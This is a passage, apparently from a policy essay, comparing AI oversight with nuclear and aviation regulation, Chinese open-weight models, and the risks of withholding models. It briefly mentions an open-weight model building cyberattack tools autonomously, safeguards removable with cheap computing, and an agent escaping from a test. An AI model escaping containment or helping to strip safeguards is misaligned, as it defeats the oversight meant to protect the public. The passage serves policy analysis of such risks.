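- **DoorDash**, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one of them would take six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately.
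- **Anysphere**, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent programmer identified it.

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Their use of the models therefore gives Chinese companies influence and publicity but no direct income, and such use is hard to measure from spending figures. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so this may change. Running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will be sent to China, but it does not remove faults or hidden behaviour in the models.

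Oversight could still have encouraged some switching. In June, a government order cut off Fable 5's customers overnight. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer or either government decides, so a cautious manager might reasonably have decided to keep an open-weight model in reserve. Nobody seems to have measured how many companies did this.

AI developed in other jurisdictions may pose considerable danger. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from China's Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committee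 also cites public reports that the attackers who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

These facts weaken the case for withholding an American model when a similar Chinese one is already available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how soon different groups would find a substitute for a withheld model. With the paper's baseline values, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders take 1.43. After a year, an attacker would have a 61% chance of having found a substitute and a defender only a 50% chance, so withholding the model would have given attackers an advantage. But petty criminals have few substitutes, so a public release would give them almost the model's full power. Commey found that each of four policies, from strict control to nearly unrestricted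 release, was best under some assumptions.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committee chairs made 12 recommendations, including developing American open-weight models and keeping Chinese ones out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Better American models would address the reasons companies gave for switching, unlike a general ban, which Olson suggests might cause many businesses to revolt.

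### Whether China would slow down

Many opponents of stricter rules argue that China would continue at full speed while American developers waited for inspectors. Olson reports that China is generally considered unlikely to cooperate with a voluntary pause. If so, American caution could give the lead to developers that the Future of Life Institute grades as less careful.

China does restrain its own developers when its leaders see a reason. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a government security assessment before offering many chatbots to the Chinese public. Baidu introduced Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until the end of August, after receiving approval. But the government's main concern was political content, and a model that passes such a review can still be good at hacking.

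In October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers some models, agents and computing clusters but exempts technology that is already public. One stated aim is to prevent misuse. The controls would show that China is willing to give up some foreign influence. But because they limit who receives a technology, not how fast Chinese companies develop it, they are weak evidence that China would agree to a slowdown.

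The committee chairs themselves give a better reason to doubt the argument. They say much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models by collecting the models' answers through fraudulent accounts. If so, slower American progress would leave those developers with less to copy. Suppose a Chinese developer improves by 10 points a year, 6 of them from copying. If American models stopped improving, the developer would slow to 4 points a year once it had copied everything available. The chairs want to stop the copying, but it also makes Chinese progress partly dependent on American progress.

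How long a safety measure takes matters more than whether China would join it. Zhipu's model was about five months behind Mythos Preview in hacking. A three-week delay for outside testing would use up roughly a seventh of that lead, and less if the developer kept training its next model in the meantime. A year-long unilateral pause would use up all of it unless the pause also slowed China considerably. So the argument is a serious objection to a long American pause but a weak one to inspections that take weeks.

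Britain is trying to get rivals to accept common rules. On November 30, 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. The compact is only a proposal for now, but China belongs to the G20, so it will have to respond in some way. An agreement on checks would lower h₂ even if it didn't limit speed, and China may accept it more readily than a pause that preserved America's lead.

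### Threatened exits and actual ones

Companies have threatened to leave, or warned that others would, more often than they have left.

| Warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI would cease operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act | He said within days that it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich |
| In August 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California safety bill, could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state | The governor vetoed the bill. The state passed the lighter SB 53 in 2025, and OpenAI kept its headquarters in San Francisco |
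| In February 2022, Meta warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe because of limits on data transfers | Both remained |

Uber and BASF moved work away, and Apple and Meta withheld products. Withholding a product is the more believable threat because it is cheap and easy to reverse, while a frontier developer that moved would give up staff, power and possibly customers.

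A threat to leave succeeds if lawmakers weaken the rule, and then nobody has to leave, so the fact that the companies stayed doesn't show that their warnings were empty. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the EU revised the timetable for several of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems in 2026. Other considerations also influenced both decisions, so it is hard to say how much the warnings mattered. But if lawmakers drop a rule because of a bluff, they give up the safety it would have added. In the earlier example, the risk would stay at 10 when strong oversight could have cut it to 6.

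## Nuclear power and aviation as precedents

A nuclear plant cannot move abroad to avoid a safety rule, and an airline has to land in Chicago to serve passengers there. American regulators could therefore regulate both industries strictly for decades with little fear of driving them away. Both became much safer, though nuclear power also became so expensive that utilities stopped ordering reactors.

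### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. *No Undue Risk*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's safety work, calls this a "conflicted mission".

The conflict became obvious over the emergency cooling systems meant to stop a reactor core from melting if a pipe broke. By spring 1971, small-scale tests had raised doubts about whether they would work. Utilities wanted faster licensing, and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor. According to another official NRC history, the AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It then announced interim safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

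The test results came out anyway, and the AEC had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rules were strict enough that some manufacturers redesigned their fuel and one utility closed an old plant instead of upgrading it. Distrust therefore led to changes in reactors. The NRC's history also defends the AEC's safety staff, who took the tests seriously and often overruled the industry, but the AEC lost the credit for that work by hiding the problem.

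Critics compared the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to a fox guarding a henhouse, and Congress divided it in 1974. Congress was responding partly to this distrust and partly to President Nixon, who had asked after the Arab oil embargo for an agency that could license reactors faster. President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and two new agencies opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). One took over research and development, and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over regulation. To protect the NRC's independence, Congress gave its five commissioners staggered five-year terms and allowed no more than three from the same party.

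Although the NRC was independent, it concentrated, as the AEC had, on the sudden break of a large pipe, which was not the main danger. Its own Reactor Safety Study found in 1975 that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, but the study's summary also made bold claims about how safe nuclear power was compared with other hazards. Critics attacked those claims, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. Many people took this as a rejection of the whole study, and it became doubtful whether the agency would use the study's methods. Two months later, a small leak and a series of human errors at Three Mile Island melted about half of a reactor core.

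### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania happened on March 28, 1979, when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel did not make this clear, so the operators cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About 144,000 people left the area over five days. The containment building held, very little radiation escaped, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

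Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and warned the rest of the industry. The NRC set up an office to do this, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, and introduced tougher training and licensing for operators.

### Why utilities policed each other

In December 1979, the utilities founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they did so because another accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every reactor in the country. Each utility's future therefore depended on the worst-run plant. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives the same reason for the utilities' support of INPO.

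Suppose each of 26 utilities has a 0.2% chance of a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is then 1 − 0.998²⁶, or 5.1%. A utility that made its own plants perfectly safe would reduce this only to 4.9%. If it instead got the other 25 to halve their risk, the chance would fall to 2.7%. Utilities also had little to lose by helping each other, because most had a local monopoly and did not compete for customers.

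Around 2010, an inspection by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. The team had about 20 people, a third of them borrowed from other utilities for that visit. INPO graded each plant from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. Once a year, its president read out all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it there. The industry's insurer charged lower premiums for plants with the best grades. INPO matched the industry's salaries, and its budget of $99 million was a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. It now also collects continuous data, which managers can use to compare their reactors with everyone else's, according to American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

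The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) kept its grades for plants secret from the public. This made it easier for plant operators to be candid, but outsiders had no way to tell whether INPO was too lenient.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure without a regulator. INPO's president set out the history in a letter that Austin (1988), an executive at the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, forwarded to the NRC. INPO told the company about declining standards in December 1984 and gave the plant its worst grade a year later. Managers responded defensively, and by late 1986 the grade had improved only to a 4. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC had learned of this from engineers the company had hired from General Electric, who reported it after the company's managers failed to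 act.

INPO had been warning the company for 27 months, but stopping the danger took whistleblowers and a regulator with the power to close the plant. Afterwards, INPO used its influence more forcefully. In a letter to the company, it called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and asked the company to show the letter to its insurer and the NRC. Several executives eventually lost their jobs. INPO also complained in the letter that the company's recovery plan had too many layers of outside monitoring, which could weaken the managers responsible for the plant. O'Neill later objected to constant auditing for a similar reason.

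### What happened to safety

The NRC's March 2009 fact sheet *Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports great improvement in nuclear plants' safety figures. *U.S. nuclear capacity factors* (Gallier, 2022) reports how much of their potential output the plants produced.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant safety events per plant | Almost 2.5 (1985) | 0.1 (2007) |
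| Unplanned automatic shutdowns, all plants | Over 500 (1985) | About 50 (2007) |
| Workers' total radiation dose | 1985 level | Less than 20% of that level (2007) |
| Share of potential output produced | 57.5% (1984–86) | Near 90% (early 2000s) |

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998) reports that industrial accident rates fell by nearly 80% between 1980 and 1997. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports that the number of significant events has stayed close to zero for more than 25 years.

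The regulator and the industry supplied these figures, but an unplanned shutdown is hard to hide because the plant stops producing electricity. Most of the figures track warning signs rather than harm to the public, which was already low, but they are still much better evidence than a list of new rules. Who deserves credit for the improvement is less clear. The Nuclear Energy Institute partly credits INPO, while the NRC emphasises its own reforms. Owners also had a commercial reason to improve, since every day without a shutdown meant more electricity to sell.

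Some critics thought oversight weakened as memories of the Three Mile Island accident faded. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not made. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protest movements with building much of the technical scrutiny, and blames a Republican Congress for attacking stricter enforcement in the 1990s. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through all but a thin steel lining at the top of the reactor vessel. The NRC had wanted to inspect the plant earlier but agreed to let it run for several more weeks. The agency's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner expense.

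### The dispute over costs

American reactors became much more expensive during this period. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that reactors under construction at the time of Three Mile Island and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build. The version published by AEI shows construction times reaching 13 to 17 years.

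Pielke mainly blames regulators for changing the rules after construction began, which forced utilities to tear out and rebuild finished work. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* also argues that regulation drove up costs. Both rely on *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which collected data from several countries. French costs rose less than American ones, so the technology alone does not explain the increase.

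Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accuse Lovering and colleagues of selecting favourable data and ignoring problems with the French figures. They also object to the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night, and so hide much of the cost of delay. Suppose a utility spends $2 billion in equal yearly payments and borrows at 10%. With interest, the plant costs about $2.6 billion if it takes six years and $3.8 billion if it takes 13, although the overnight cost is the same.

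Three Mile Island cannot explain the whole increase. According to the Cato Institute, costs had already risen by 190% among the 48 reactors that utilities began from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. Regulation may have caused part of that earlier rise, since the AEC was already tightening its rules. By 1976, a small plant at Humboldt Bay in California had received orders for 64 safety upgrades.

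*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020), the most detailed engineering study, found many causes of cost overruns. It reports that plants begun after 1970 exceeded their budgets by an average of 241%. Indirect expenses such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the increase in costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision may have been a response to safety rules. But the study also found that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one, according to MIT News, and regulation explains this less well.

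Public opposition also added costs. After Three Mile Island, a plant needed a workable evacuation plan before it could operate. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant, and refused to help plan an evacuation. The utility finished the plant for about $6 billion but never ran it commercially.

American electricity use, which had been doubling about every ten years, also grew much more slowly after 1973, and high interest rates made long projects harder to finance. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, many of them before the Three Mile Island accident. In the 1980s the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined demand, costs, regulation and public acceptance together and called nuclear power an option that "no electric utility would seriously consider".

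Regulation was probably a major cause of nuclear construction costs, especially where rules changed during construction, but nobody has shown that it caused most of them. A rule is much cheaper to follow if it applies before a company pours concrete than if it arrives five years later. Rule changes may affect AI developers less because they train a new model in months rather than a decade.

### The harm from burning coal instead

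Not building a nuclear reactor avoids the risk of a meltdown, but the power station built instead may kill people in a less noticeable way. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman et al., 2023) attributes 460,000 deaths among older Americans between 1999 and 2020 to fine particles from coal plants. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by replacing fossil fuels.

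These totals do not measure how many deaths distrust caused. The country turned out not to need the electricity from some of the cancelled reactors, and others might have replaced gas, which is cleaner than coal. Severnini (2017) studied a more direct case in *Impacts of nuclear plant shutdown on coal-fired power generation and infant health in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s*. When the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two nuclear plants in 1985 over safety concerns, coal plants made up almost all the lost output. Air pollution rose near the coal plants, and babies born in the most affected places weighed less.

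This is an example of C, the loss from refusing to rely on something, in the extended version of Coleman's formula. The NRC was responsible for preventing reactor accidents, but not for coal smoke. The blogger Devanney complains that INPO has the same problem, with no way of balancing safety against cost. An AI regulator that counted only the accidents it prevented could also overlook the losses from not relying on AI.

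### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

In the 1950s, only about one American in five was willing to fly, so aircraft makers and airlines had a strong commercial reason to prevent crashes. Between 1955 and 1991, the number of airline flights grew at least tenfold while major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five, so the accident rate per flight fell by more than 95%. Jet engines, radar and better training all contributed, so oversight explains only part of the decline.

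In the United States, separate agencies regulate aviation and investigate its accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and licenses pilots and aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, including any mistakes by the FAA. In 1974, the year it divided the Atomic Energy Commission, Congress passed a law moving the Board out of the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA. The Board cannot order changes, but it publishes recommendations, and the FAA must reply to them.

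Crash investigations miss most flying mistakes, because most don't cause a crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at TWA.

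The FAA created a reporting scheme in 1975 and promised limited immunity. Few pilots wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which knew about aircraft and had no power to punish anyone, took over the collection of reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports.

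In the earlier formula for disclosure, the scheme lowers R, what people stand to lose by reporting, without lowering the penalty for deliberate misconduct. It also does not rely on anyone's goodwill, because the FAA does not receive the names of people who report. The number of reports cannot be used to measure how safe flying is, because people choose whether to report.

Someone also has to act on the reports. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that aircraft had come dangerously close there 85 times in just over three years. The FAA already had the data but had not closed the helicopter route.

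### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS to correct how the plane handled with its larger engines, and had not mentioned it in pilots' manuals.

The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing. The agency has long delegated such work, and largely has to, because manufacturers employ far more specialists than it does. But under a system in force since 2009, the Boeing employees who did this work on the FAA's behalf reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

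The official inquiries agreed on many of the facts but disagreed about how much to blame delegation:

- **The House transportation committee** concluded in 2020 that delegation had created conflicts of interest. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to an MCAS failure in a simulator, far longer than the four seconds Boeing assumed. Several of the employees acting for the FAA knew this, and none of them told the agency. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed simulator training, which gave the company a reason to play down the changes.
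- **An international panel of regulators** found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.
- **The Transportation Department's inspector general** found in 2021 that Boeing had greatly increased the software's power during development without explaining this properly to the FAA's certification engineers. Some FAA flight-test staff knew, but the information did not reach the right colleagues.
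- **A committee appointed by the transportation secretary** defended delegation in 2020 as an effective system that needed improvement, and warned that abandoning it could make flying less safe.

The committee's defence is reasonable, since an FAA without Boeing's help would probably understand new planes even less. The stronger criticism is that the FAA delegated work without keeping enough expertise to notice what was missing. In December 2018, after the first crash, it estimated that the planes could have 15 more fatal crashes over their lifetimes without a fix, but it let them keep flying while Boeing worked on one. After the second crash, China grounded the plane two days before the United States did, so having several independent regulators protected passengers while the FAA hesitated.

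In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act for it and introduced fines for managers who interfere with them. It also required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and gave their employees whistleblower protection. A review panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. The law had not fixed Boeing's factories either. A month before the report, a fuselage panel blew off a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, though nobody died.

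### Which conditions AI meets

Nuclear power and aviation can suggest what makes distrust useful, but they cannot prove it, because people cite them for having become safe and each went through several reforms at once. Similar arrangements failed in other industries. American chemical companies also shared a reputation, but their code had no inspections or penalties and made no measurable difference. In 2004, US regulators let large investment banks assess many of their own risks under a voluntary programme, which the regulators' chairman called "fundamentally flawed" after the 2008 crisis.

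| Condition | US nuclear power | Aviation | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | Mostly, through shutdowns and required reports | Yes, with flight recorders to explain them | Partly; companies may trace an incident months later |
| Fast feedback | Many small faults, few accidents | Thousands of flights a day | Fast for common faults, little for catastrophes |
| Few firms | 26 utilities in 2010 | Two main makers of large jets, many airlines | A handful of leaders, but anyone can run open-weight models |
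| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong for airlines, weaker for manufacturers | Moderate |
| Hard to relocate | Yes | Yes, for anyone serving the market | Companies mostly, training runs less so |
| Skilled regulator | Yes, after decades | Yes, but too few people | Developing, and short of staff |

AI clearly meets only the condition about the number of firms, and only at the frontier. Having few firms makes regular inspection affordable but does less to control models after release. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, but nobody can withdraw a model from use once people have downloaded it.

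AI incidents are becoming more visible. Those that OpenAI published in 2026 resemble the near misses that pilots report to NASA, and an independent body could collect such reports from every developer. But nobody has a tested way to estimate how close an AI incident, such as an agent escaping from a test, came to disaster. In nuclear power, the NRC can estimate that a particular fault gave a reactor a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, because engineers know which pumps and valves would also have had to fail.

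Shared reputation is probably the weakest part of the comparison with INPO. The Hugging Face breach alarmed OpenAI's rivals, but an AI developer can also win customers when a competitor has a scandal, which utilities with local monopolies could not do. Those utilities could also lend each other their best engineers without giving away an advantage, while AI developers have to worry about trade secrets and antitrust law. An INPO for AI would therefore need more outside pressure than the original, which depended on an insurer and on a regulator that could close plants.

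Governments can change the regulator's skill more directly than the other conditions. INPO matched the industry's pay, while the FAA tried to use 45 people to supervise 1,500. A government that lets AI developers run most of their own tests will need enough specialists to notice when a result is missing.
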